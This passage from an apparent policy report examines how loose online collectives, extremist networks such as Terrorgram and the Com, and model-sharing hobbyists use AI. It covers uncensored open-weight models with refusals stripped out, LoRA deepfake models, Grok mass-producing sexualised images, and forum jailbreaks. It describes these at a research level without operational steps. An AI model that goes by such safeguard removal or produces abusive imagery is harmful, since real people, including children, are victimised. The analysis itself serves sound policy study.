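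Franco had died in the meantime, so ETA's structure was not the only thing that changed. Heger and colleagues are wrong that ETA carried out no attacks in 1993, which they attribute to the capture of its leaders the year before. An ETA bomb killed seven people in Madrid that June, and the Global Terrorism Database has lost its records for that year. Their observation that ETA's leaders declared a ceasefire in 1998 and ETA killed nobody in 1999 is more useful, because a leaderless movement has nobody who could keep such a promise.

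Competition between groups may also matter. In *Friends, Enemies, and Rivals*, Asal, Phillips and Rethemeyer studied 580 organisations between 1998 and 2007 and found that groups with more allies were more lethal, and that rivalries probably mattered even more. One explanation is that rivals try to outdo one another for the attention of the same supporters. Individuals in an online network can also compete in this way.

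### How much online exposure matters

How much harm a loose network can do by publishing alone depends partly on how readily extremist material turns ordinary readers into attackers. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, pooled 53 studies of 23 media-related risk factors, separating support for violence from involvement in it. In experiments, a single exposure to material expected to radicalise people had a very small effect, even on participants with aggressive tendencies. Most kinds of media use were almost unrelated to radicalisation.

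Wolfowicz and colleagues found that, compared with other known risk factors, exposure to radical content online had a small link with radical attitudes but a relatively large link with violent behaviour, whether people came across the content or went looking for it. They rated the quality of this evidence as low. People who already lean towards violence probably seek out violent propaganda, which would create the same correlation even if the propaganda had no effect on them.

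Other reviews found the same gap. *Radicalization and the internet*, which covers 382 publications from 2000 to 2025, describes the internet as a catalyst rather than a root cause and finds that longitudinal and causal studies are still scarce. *Public Mental Health Approaches to Online Radicalisation* searched for studies of such approaches and found none that met its criteria.

Exposure is also a poor way to pick out future attackers. In a British survey reported in *Distinct patterns of incidental exposure to and active selection of radicalizing information*, 6.8% of people had ever looked for violent extremist material online. If that held for all British adults, it would be more than three million people, whereas the police make a few hundred terrorism arrests a year. Searching was less common among Belgian teenagers and young adults, 96.2% of whom had never looked for radicalising material,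 though about half had come across some by accident.

These findings are consistent with propaganda having little effect on average but occasionally leading a viewer to kill. Suppose that a video made one viewer in 100,000 violent. An experiment with 1,000 participants would almost certainly find nothing, but a million viewers would produce about ten attackers. Detecting such a rare effect would require showing serious propaganda to huge numbers of people and waiting to see whether any became violent, which would be unethical. The small average effects are good evidence that propaganda does not convert people in large numbers, but the studies barely test whether it converts a rare few.

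People who radicalise mainly online also seem to be less dangerous. *Online Radicalisation*, a review by the British research centre CREST, distinguishes pathways that run mainly online, mainly offline or through both. People on the mixed pathway showed the strongest intent and engagement, and those on the offline pathway had the greatest capability. The online group ranked lowest on intent, engagement and capability. This gives Hoffman some support, since practical ability seems to come from meeting people in person.

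### Terrorgram and the Com

The Terrorgram Collective was a small group that ran neo-Nazi channels on the messaging app Telegram. It promoted accelerationism, the belief that attacks will speed up the collapse of society and clear the way for a white state. In September 2024 US prosecutors charged a woman in California and a man in Idaho with leading it. They alleged that the two had solicited hate crimes and the murder of federal officials, circulated a list of people to assassinate, and praised past attackers as "saints". The woman pleaded guilty in 2025.

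Prosecutors linked the collective to a 19-year-old who killed two people outside a gay bar in Bratislava in 2022, a stabbing in Turkey that injured five people, and a plot to attack the electricity supply in New Jersey. The Bratislava attacker thanked the collective in his manifesto, which is better evidence of influence than most cases offer, though he might have killed anyway.

The collective resembled a closed cell of editors, its readers formed an open network, and the attackers acted alone. Beam had hoped for something like this, in which writers inspire strangers to act. The title of "saint" adds a reward that he did not have, because it gives a lone attacker an audience and a ranking. It probably also encourages the kind of rivalry that Asal and colleagues found among organisations. The known death toll is small and would not count as severe under an AI developer's framework.

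The Com, short for "the community", is much larger and has no political programme. The FBI described it in July 2025 as an international, mostly English-speaking network of thousands of people, typically aged between 11 and 25. It divided the Com into three overlapping parts, which focus on hacking, physical violence for hire and extortion.

764 is one of the extortion networks. A 15-year-old in Texas started it in 2021, and a court later sentenced him to 80 years in prison over images of child abuse. Members befriend children online, obtain compromising images and use them to force the children into further abuse or self-harm. US prosecutors, who charged two more alleged leaders in April 2025, say members exchange this material for status and entry to inner circles. By then the FBI had more than 250 open investigations into 764 and similar networks.

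The network can solve Olson's problem of rewarding contributors by granting status, instead of wages, to people who bring in new material. Each new member adds victims. AI developers cover child abuse of this kind in their ordinary usage rules, not their severe-harm frameworks. This abuse is still the clearest case here of a loose network multiplying harm, because recruits learn from one another and compete.

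The Com's hacking side has done the most economic damage. Investigators connect it with Scattered Spider, the name security firms gave to a shifting set of young hackers who trick companies' help desks into giving them access. An attack in September 2023 cost the casino company MGM Resorts about $100 million. In September 2025, US prosecutors charged a 19-year-old Briton with involvement in at least 120 intrusions and said victims had paid at least $115 million in ransoms.

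These sums are far larger than anything hacktivist volunteers have achieved, and no state appears to have been behind the attacks. A few people with the right skills found one another in a large, loose network, worked together as a closed cell for one or several operations, and split up. The usual threat model of a criminal gang covers each cell reasonably well, but it leaves out the network, which supplies the next cell and lets members pass on what worked. The network therefore matters even when every serious attack comes from a handful of people. It also blurs the line between hacktivism, crime and extremism, since the same teenager may move from one part of the Com to another.

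### A gun that an online community designed

In March 2020 a German designer who called himself JStark released files for the FGC-9, a largely 3D-printed firearm meant for people in countries with strict gun laws. He published it through Deterrence Dispensed, an online community of hobbyists who designed guns, tested one another's work and shared improvements. Other members helped to produce a second version the following year. JStark died in 2021, soon after German police raided his home, but the design stayed in circulation.

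This community is the best counterexample to the idea that loose groups produce only talk. It had no commander and its members were scattered over several countries, but they made a working gun that strangers could copy. Rebels in Myanmar used the gun after the 2021 coup. Police in several European countries have seized copies, and courts have convicted far-right extremists who made or tried to make them.

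The project suited a loose group for several reasons. A few skilled people did most of the design for everyone else, as in Oliver and Marwell's account of shared goods. Testers found out quickly whether a change worked and could report back without knowing one another. Many participants were hobbyists who broke no law where they lived, so the community could discuss its work openly.

The effect on violence has been modest so far. Making the gun still takes patience and some practical skill, and terrorists in Europe usually have easier options, such as knives, vehicles and illegally bought guns. No mass-casualty attack in Europe is publicly known to have involved the gun. It matters most to people who cannot get a firearm any other way, including many lone actors in countries with strict gun laws.

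### Why weapons of mass casualties are different

Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard it is to move from guns to chemical or biological weapons. The sect had about 10,000 members in Japan, trained scientists, its own laboratories and a leader whom followers obeyed without question. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and injured thousands. Its biological programme ran for years and, as far as investigators could establish, harmed nobody.

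In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley offered an explanation that applies well beyond Aum. Much of the knowledge needed for a biological weapon is tacit, so people acquire it through practice and cannot fully write it down. It also tends to be spread across a team, with each member knowing part of the work and how it fits with the others' parts. Soviet scientists, for instance, needed years to reproduce a weapon at a new site, even with written procedures from the old one and help from experienced staff.

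Such knowledge survives only if the team stays together for a long time and its members can talk openly about what went wrong. A secret programme makes both harder, because leaders who fear leaks keep people apart. Ouagrham-Gormley thought this happened in Aum, where internal secrecy and a preference for loyalty over competence did much to spoil the work. So a hierarchy does not guarantee success, and Kilberg's compromise between security and efficiency is especially damaging to a project of this kind.

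Loose groups do poorly by this standard because they have high turnover, no shared workplace and nobody who can make members finish dull or dangerous work. Heger and colleagues mention a related argument that networks may be poor at passing on nuclear weapons technology because the information is so complex. The printed gun is consistent with this argument, because a hobbyist learns within minutes whether a gun part fits and can describe the fault to strangers, whereas someone developing a weapon in secret gets slow, ambiguous results and cannot safely ask for help in an open channel.

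Cases of people acting without an organisation support the same conclusion. In *An Army of One* (2014), Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson examined cases in which lone actors and autonomous cells had pursued or used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and found recurrent interest but little capability. The main exception is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. He had spent his career in the sort of stable team that Ouagrham-Gormley describes.

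AI developers therefore have a good reason not to treat loose collectives as potential weapon builders in their threat models. The case for leaving these groups out altogether is weaker, because a large movement may attract a rare insider who already has the skill, or may spread something, such as a stolen model, that a better-organised actor then uses.

Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from programmes that ended before 2000. AI could weaken her argument if a model can coach a novice as an experienced colleague would, and trials of AI help in biology are starting to measure this. But better coaching would mostly help a lone actor or a closed cell. It would not reduce the turnover or improve the poor secrecy that make an open group a bad place for such a project.

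### AI as propagandist and recruiter

Propaganda is easier for a loose group, but until recently it depended on people with rare skills. *When AI Agents Recruit* (Yeo, 2026), published by a Singapore research school, gives two examples from South-East Asia. Aman Abdurrahman, an Indonesian ideologue, built his reputation by translating Arabic jihadist texts while in prison, and his translations later inspired a Malaysian who attacked a police station. Muhammad Wanndy, a Malaysian in Syria, recruited through personal conversations on Facebook and Telegram. AI can now do the translating, and a chatbot can hold many conversations at once.

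Yeo worries most about AI agents that would look for vulnerable people, approach them under false identities and stay in touch with them until they join a private group. He says there is no evidence yet of anyone using chatbots to radicalise people in an organised way, but he cites individual cases, including two Singaporean teenagers who pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long exchanges with chatbots. He thinks the chatbots reinforced beliefs the teenagers already held.

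For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held day-long workshops with 43 specialists in areas such as violent extremism, harassment and child safety. The specialists thought that AI made sophisticated propaganda easier for extremists to produce, and that attackers would outpace defenders at first. For example, platforms share digital fingerprints of known terrorist material, which covered about 408,000 images, videos and texts in early 2024, but these fingerprints do not catch new material. These are informed opinions, not measurements of how much propaganda anyone produced or whom it persuaded.

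The exposure studies suggest that more propaganda alone would change little, since most people ignore it and a single viewing has almost no effect. They are less reassuring about an automated recruiter, because nobody in those experiments talked to a persuasive companion every day for six months. A closer comparison is Wanndy, whose influence came from attention to individuals. If an agent could provide that attention even moderately well, the rare conversions in the earlier calculation would become more common, and the number of people an extremist could reach would no longer depend on how many recruiters the movement had.

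A single person could run such agents, so automated recruitment might help lone propagandists more than established networks. Lone propagandists might also gain a network if their recruits end up in the same channel and start talking to one another. CREST's findings on capability suggest that the offline part of the process remains a bottleneck. Yeo proposes that lawmakers forbid AI agents from contacting people unsolicited, and that platforms tie each account to a human. The first rule would constrain companies and law-abiding users more than extremists, but the second could slow down anyone who needs thousands of false identities.

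### AI as a grievance

AI may also give new movements something to attack. When an automated system replaces a worker, denies someone a benefit or selects what to strike in war, it can be hard to tell who made the decision. Someone who wants revenge may then choose a visible target, such as an executive, a researcher, a local politician or a data centre. If technology also changes faster than laws and welfare systems can respond, lawful complaint may seem pointless. By this argument, AI raises the risk of political violence even if violent people don't use it.

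Two incidents in April 2026 are the main recent evidence. Someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Four days later, according to US prosecutors, a 20-year-old threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had written that the race to build AI would probably lead to human extinction. Courts have yet to establish the facts, and there is no public evidence that an organisation was behind either attack.

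Attacks on AI infrastructure could spread without a leader, as attacks on British phone masts did in 2020. A false belief that 5G masts caused COVID-19 circulated on social media, and people attacked about 90 of them. They needed little more than a shared story, easily found targets and news of earlier attacks, much as Garfinkel described for the Earth Liberation Front. Data centres and power lines are also easy to find, and some complaints about AI are much better founded than the one about 5G.

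One objection to this argument is that hundreds of millions of people worry about AI and hardly any have attacked anyone. Grievance is at most one condition among several. Most opposition to AI is lawful politics, so a government that treated it as extremism could close some of the lawful channels whose loss the argument warns about. The argument also covers violence that AI threat models are not built to measure. A person who shoots at a councillor's house gets no uplift from a model, and no refusal, filter or account ban would have stopped the attack.

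## Communities that modify and share open AI models

The hobbyists behind the FGC-9 released files that strangers could copy without understanding how the gun worked. Far more people share modified AI models in much the same way. They meet on hosting sites such as Hugging Face, which holds many kinds of AI models, and Civitai, which specialises in image generators. Members post models and comment and build on each other's, and nobody can give orders. Most members have no common cause, so these communities as a whole are closer to suppliers of loose collectives than to collectives themselves. Some groups within them do fit the definition of a loose collective, such as forums whose members make sexual images of real people without their consent.

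### How modifying a model became a hobby

An AI model's behaviour depends on large grids of numbers called weight matrices. Full retraining adjusts every number in them, which for a large model requires hardware that few individuals can afford. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original numbers unchanged and trains a small add-on for each matrix. The add-on is the product of two narrow matrices, one with a row for each of the original's outputs and the other with a column for each of its inputs. They share a small inner dimension called the rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the add-on's size as rank × (inputs + outputs).

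A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs contains 16,777,216 numbers. A rank-16 LoRA (low-rank adaptation) add-on for that matrix contains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or under 1% as many. For GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed to about a third.

The add-on, which hobbyists call "a LoRA", is a separate file that its maker can easily post and that anyone who already has the base model can load on top. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports, based on descriptions and tutorials, that making an add-on for an image generator takes around 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a good home computer. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that users now adapt most newer generative models this way, and that Hugging Face was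 gaining more than 100,000 models a month.

### Who does what

A company such as Meta or Alibaba pays to train a base model and publishes its weights. Somebody else adapts it, and often a third person compresses the result and converts it into formats that run on ordinary computers. A user with no technical skill can then install an app that runs the model without having to deal with any of these steps.

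In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs traced how people make and repackage "uncensored" language models, whose makers have deliberately removed the refusals that the developer trained in. The company searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used an AI classifier to sort 17,727 candidates. It counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or 2.4 copies per original. At least 1,055 accounts made originals and at least 1,011 repackaged them, and 24% of the makers also repackaged models. The researchers saw no explicit coordination between makers and packagers, who worked from whatever others had posted.

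Among makers, 61% published only one model. Packaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts having made 52% of the copies. The largest operates as a partly automated service that takes requests from the public. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models, about 6% of them uncensored, and who may hardly notice which ones are. A threat model that starts from an actor's intent would leave him out, although his work makes harmful models easier to use.

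Modifying a model is a best-shot task, because everyone can use one successful result. One prolific maker's 192 original modified models led to about 1,800 copies by other people. Hirshleifer's analysis predicts that voluntary groups will under-provide such goods, but here the supply grew quickly, from about 89 new originals a month to about 338 after a simpler modification tool appeared in November 2025. When the work is a hobby and takes an evening, Oliver and Marwell's account of enthusiasts is a better guide than theories of free riding.

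It is unclear whether the surge in uncensored models led to more use. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built on such models. The number of new applications began to climb in mid-2025, months before the surge, at about the time a popular way of installing models on home computers matured. If one good version is enough for everybody, additional versions add little, while easier installation brings in people who could not have used any of them.

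10a Labs classed 25% of these applications as explicitly malicious. Nobody checked the classifier against human judgement, so that figure is rough. Counts that rest on search terms alone are rougher still. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) gathered 17,104 language models related to the "uncensored" label, almost as many as 10a Labs started with before it discarded 30% as false matches and separated the copies from the originals. The label also overstates what the models do. In an earlier study that 10a Labs cites, uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, and a model can comply without giving a competent answer.

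### Models of real people

The largest body of evidence on harm concerns images. Hawkins and colleagues collected all 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. These had 14.9 million downloads in total, and 80% were LoRAs. In a separate sample of popular image models, which the researchers labelled by hand, 96% of those that depicted a real person depicted a woman. Some of the people in the "Celebrity" models were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

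The 2,804 people who uploaded these models follow the same pattern as the makers of uncensored language models. About half shared just one model, and one person shared 975. Money seems to have mattered little, since tips on all the models totaled roughly $1,500.

Download counts do not show how people used the models. Only 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% had tags such as "nude", but makers had a reason to avoid those tags because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate images with the models, for ethical reasons, so the share that people used for abuse is unknown.

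In a broader count, *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosting sites for image models that their makers advertised for purposes the sites prohibit or restrict. It found 23,947 up to May 2026, and 95% were LoRAs. This total is not a count of abusive models, because it counts every version and copy separately, 38% of the models infringe intellectual property, for example by imitating cartoon characters, and many of the sexual ones don't depict real people. The most serious categories are smaller, with 935 models of real people and 1,105 that put minors in sexual contexts.

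Only one model fell into the category of hate, harassment and extremism, so the extremist networks described in the previous section seem to make little use of public image hubs. However, Wang and colleagues used just ten search terms for that category and could easily have missed models with coded names.

They also measured something close to uplift. They gave the same harmful prompts to 170 of the modified models and to the 18 base models they were built from, and had another AI model rate the harmfulness of the images from 1 to 5. On prompts that matched each modified model's speciality, the modified models averaged 3.42 and the base models 3.07. Much of the capability was therefore already in the base models. The gain may be larger for images of a particular person, which a base model often cannot produce.

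Removing a model from one site does little to limit access. Other sites had mirrored about 41% of the models that Wang and colleagues found, and about 12% were still available on an archive after the original host had banned them. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

### Requests, makers and teachers

Once someone has finished a model that makes pictures of a film star, everyone who wants such pictures can use it. Making pictures of a classmate takes new work for each victim, so each maker's work adds to the total, and the number of willing makers limits how much gets made.

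Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied a 4chan board where people ask for sexual images of others. Over 41 days in early 2026, they identified 24,105 abusive images and videos. About 56% showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research, although one marketplace studied earlier allowed only celebrity targets. Open-weight models dominated production. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42% of the fully synthetic images, and the Wan model for two-thirds of the videos.

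Of 16,876 requests, 22.6% got a result. About a fifth of all items came from 61 named users who each posted at least five. Some of them set rules about whom they would accept as a target, or asked for the victim's name and relationship to the requester. They could not command anyone, but their rules affected who was harmed, much as Freeman would have expected of an informal elite.

*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examined a different 4chan board and six Reddit forums between June and November 2025. On 4chan, only 3.7% of all requests and 0.4% of image requests got an answer. The two studies' results differ partly because Medeiros and colleagues counted only direct replies, while Cui and colleagues looked for the same face anywhere in the thread. In both studies, most people who asked got nothing. By contrast, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*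 (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) found that Civitai users who offered payment for a model or image, usually about $6, awarded the money in 84% of 4,847 cases. Most of those requests were for something other than abuse, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Olson's point about rewards that go only to contributors. About 62% of the requests were for LoRAs, tools that buyers can reuse and pass on.

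People who cannot get an image from somebody else may learn to make it. Among named users on the 4chan board, Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 who began as onlookers or requesters and later posted images of their own. Of these, 40 had earlier exchanged posts with someone who taught others, although teaching made up only 1.3% of all posts. This suggests that teaching may matter, but the study does not report how many people had the same contact and never made anything. More than 95% of posts were anonymous, so the 71 may be unusual. If teaching does matter, the forum recruits makers roughly as the Com recruits abusers, except that the skill now takes far less time to learn.

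### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of such abuse in 2025, a rise of 14% (*'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and open-source video models became much more widely available that year, according to its page *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*.

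If the charity counted both years the same way, the number of still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. A real fall seems unlikely. The charity says its totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. The jump in videos is too large for changes in searching and reporting to explain fully, but the totals are a poor measure of how much material exists.

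### What Grok did in eleven days

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days and judged 65% of the sample to be sexualised. This implies about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children, as The Star reported in *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026). The estimate for children rests on only about 100 images, so it could be off by a fifth in either direction through chance alone. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million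 or more.

The 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied produced about 590 items a day, while Grok produced about 273,000, more than 400 times as many. Grok's total includes much milder pictures, such as women in bikinis, but no plausible adjustment for this would close the gap. A mainstream product with weak safeguards produced far more than years of community effort had made possible. Its users didn't need skill or a group, and didn't have to put up with unanswered requests.

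This supports the prediction that strong AI makes loose groups less necessary. But the users could see one another's requests and the results, so the episode may have spread like the riots in Granovetter's model, with each visible request making the next one easier.

The company could also limit the abuse centrally. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate Grok app went on undressing people, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Nobody can do the same to a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Cui and colleagues began collecting posts about two weeks after X's restriction and still counted around 400 requests a day. They had no earlier figures for the same board, so it is unclear whether Grok had drawn people away from it or sent new ones there.

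### How fast abilities spread

A safeguard on a closed model, which users can reach only through its developer, delays misuse until an open-weight model can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

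How far open models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares results on 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

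Hobbyists are further behind than these figures suggest. The strongest open-weight models need hardware that few people own, and 41% of the models in 10a Labs' collection have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on a laptop or a home graphics card. A community could rent computers to run a bigger model, but its members would have to split the bill, and the provider might notice what they were doing. The four-month lag applies to well-funded criminal groups and states. Most members of a loose collective have to wait longer, until small models catch up.

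### The case for openness

Almost everything on model-sharing sites is ordinary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including a family of 147 descended from one IBM model over five generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes about a fifth of downloads to fine-tuned models, so modification is a normal way to use AI. People adapt models to small languages and specialist work, or run them at home to keep their data private. Researchers need model weights to study how models work and to test whether safeguards hold.

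The share of worrying models varies a lot by site. In Hawkins and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, about 4% of the image models on Hugging Face depicted real people, compared with 18% on Civitai. Models labelled "uncensored" also have lawful uses. For example, a novelist or a security tester may want a model that doesn't refuse requests. 10a Labs classed 75% of the applications it found as ambiguous.

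Acting against the few large packagers would be the most efficient way to reduce the supply of uncensored models, but it would also remove thousands of harmless models that people rely on. Rules in one country would cover only some of the base models. Models from Chinese developers were the source of 38% of the uncensored collection, and of about half the new additions by 2025.

The strongest argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. 4chan users found most of their sexual image models on an archive. The original host had deleted 63% of these models at least once, but all of them were still available there. This is a reason to test a model thoroughly, including after attempts to modify it, before publishing its weights. It is a weaker reason to oppose open release in general, because most models pose little danger, whoever uses them.

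### Whether image abuse predicts cyber or biological harm

Image abuse is the clearest case of a loose community using open models to do serious harm. It may be a poor guide to whether such communities could do worse, because several things make it unusually easy. The maker can see at a glance whether an image has worked. The image does harm as soon as someone posts it, with no further step that could fail. Small models are good enough to make the images, and the maker has no defences to get past.

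Cyberattacks share some of these features. Volunteers can test and improve one another's programs, as the gun designers did with their parts. Among the packaging chain's applications, 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools, many of them probably legitimate, and nine programs dedicated to generating malicious software. But removing a model's refusals only uncovers what it can already do, and a model that fits on a laptop is mediocre at hacking. Targets also defend themselves, and because open models lag the best closed ones by several months, targets have a chance to repair flaws that the closed models find first. The next section covers criminals' experience with modified models, which is better evidence on this than anything from image forums.

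Biological weapons are even further from what these communities do. A modified model could offer only text, but the obstacles that Ouagrham-Gormley described arise in the laboratory. People made the thousands of add-ons on Civitai because they saw results within minutes, which is not possible when developing a biological weapon.

Image-model communities are a much better guide to how models spread. They show that one person's modification can reach everyone through a few packagers who may not care what it does, and that copies remain available after a ban. Neither depends on the model's subject. If a developer released the weights of a model that could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work, the community would probably never produce a weapon, but it could put the model within reach of a lone scientist or closed cell that might.

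## AI use seen in forums, company records and incident reports

Hackers get slower and less certain results from AI than image makers do, so their experience is a useful check on what models seem able to do in tests. The evidence comes from cybercrime forums, AI companies' records of banned accounts, and published reports of attacks. In 2026 these sources seemed to conflict. Researchers who had read thousands of forum threads advised policymakers not to panic, but Anthropic found that the attackers it banned were becoming more dangerous, and by December the FBI was warning of automated attacks on government agencies.

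### What forum members made of AI

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words connected with AI. They kept the 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. Two researchers read 3,203 of these closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them after sorting the threads by topic, and an AI model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain language and an AI system writes it. One of the researchers also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

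The random sample mattered because the threads the AI model picked would have given a misleading picture on their own. They were longer and more relevant, but less than 3% of the collection dealt with vibe coding. Any list of attacks compiled by looking for AI has the same bias.

Hughes and colleagues compared what they read on the forums with two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after an anime series, AI agents become a crime gang in a box that one person can run, so an individual replaces a group. In "Vibercrime", people adopt coding assistants piecemeal and some beginners enter the market with shoddy products, but criminals go on working together much as before. The forums showed a little of each. Criminals used AI much as ordinary programmers did, and the researchers saw hints of the Stand-Alone Complex only in areas that were already heavily automated, such as spam websites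 and fake social media accounts.

Beginners got very little out of AI. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack from a chatbot or used one to build a working tool. Beginners could already buy or copy ready-made scripts, so AI did not remove what was holding them back. People who could already program did save time, mostly on ordinary coding and often in their day jobs, but they insisted that a user has to know enough to notice when the AI is wrong. Nobody gave a credible account of finding a new software flaw with AI.

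Modified models did no better. Until late 2024 people regularly advertised "Dark AI" services, chatbots without refusals that they had supposedly trained for crime. Most replies were requests for free access. The apparent developers of one much-publicised service closed it and admitted that anyone could get the same results from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. In a 2023 study that Hughes and colleagues cite, Lin and colleagues examined 212 such services and found that they ran on only eight underlying systems, so a group that tried all 212 would have had closer to eight independent chances of success.

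Jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week. This weakens the worry that one member's success defeats a safeguard for everyone. Forum members turned to sharing jailbreaks for open-weight models, but found these models slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of AI companies, say there is compelling evidence that safeguards add friction. Some people still bypassed safeguards in 2026 with more elaborate methods.

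Two of the findings bear on loose groups. First, newcomers valued the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge, and resented chatbot-written posts because they had come to talk to people. Bennett and Segerberg's idea that taking part is its own reward seems to hold here, and an AI tutor does not supply that reward. Second, no community formed around using AI for hacking. Unlike the makers of image models, forum members shared hardly any instructions for writing malicious software with AI or automated tools for running a criminal business, though they did share jailbreaks and money-making schemes. If AI strengthens loose groups through shared tools, it had not visibly done so on these forums by the end of 2025.

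AI made more difference to fraud and harassment. Romance scammers used it to write messages and clone voices, though they complained that potential victims had grown suspicious or were talking to chatbots instead. In 2023 one seller offered sexualised images of any woman for a dollar each, using a system built with three partners. The four were a closed cell selling to a crowd, and the buyers needed no skill.

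Hughes and colleagues later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, for a total of 175,290 threads, and read 575 of them. If the archive covered the same forums in the same way, the number of new threads a month roughly quadrupled. From January 2026, forum members began using Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers, as the software industry did. This gave them little advantage over one another because AI-assisted coding became standard. Many people announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it, and beginners still struggled.

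The study's main limitation is that it covers only forums anyone can join. It misses invitation-only groups, people who only talk privately, and people who have moved to Telegram and Discord, where most hacktivists organise. Someone with a method that works also has a reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that if AI had changed hacking, somebody would be selling the tools or lessons, as happened with earlier innovations. That is reasonable for people who want money, but less so for hacktivists, who would probably give a tool away in their own channel. Markets also take time to appear, and the study ended in the same month that a free AI hacking tool called ARTEX came out.

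### What Anthropic found in 832 banned accounts

AI companies can see users' requests to their models, which forum researchers cannot. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, producing 13,873 observations.

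Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user seemed to pose, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Risk analysts often multiply such factors, so that a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru's team added them so they would notice, for example, a user who had built working malicious software but had no known victim. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

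The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If the accounts were split evenly between the two halves, the number rose from about 140 to about 230, an increase far too large to be chance. Part of it may come from better detection, as Guru and colleagues say. Selection may also have contributed, because they included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and users who go further into an attack leave more detail. The study cannot show whether the number of attackers grew, although that is its first key finding, because the 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned.

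Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69% sought help building tools such as malicious software, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. In the second half of the year, requests shifted somewhat from building tools towards work that implies the user has already broken in. Some of the requests for this later-stage work came from users with low or middling skill.

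Guru and colleagues found that a user's assessed technical skill correlated with the rest of the risk score at only r = 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The contrast with the forum study, where only skilled people benefited, may come partly from whom each study leaves out. Beginners who gave up after a few useless answers would complain on a forum, but they would rarely do enough for Anthropic to ban them, let alone describe their activity in detail. Among the users Anthropic did describe, skill will seem to matter less than it does among everyone who tries. The studies also measure different things, since forum members report whether AI worked and the score measures how alarming the use was.

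The low correlation is good evidence that investigators can't rank banned users by skill alone, but weak evidence that AI turns novices into capable attackers, because the share of low-skill users who attempt live operations could have risen without a larger share succeeding.

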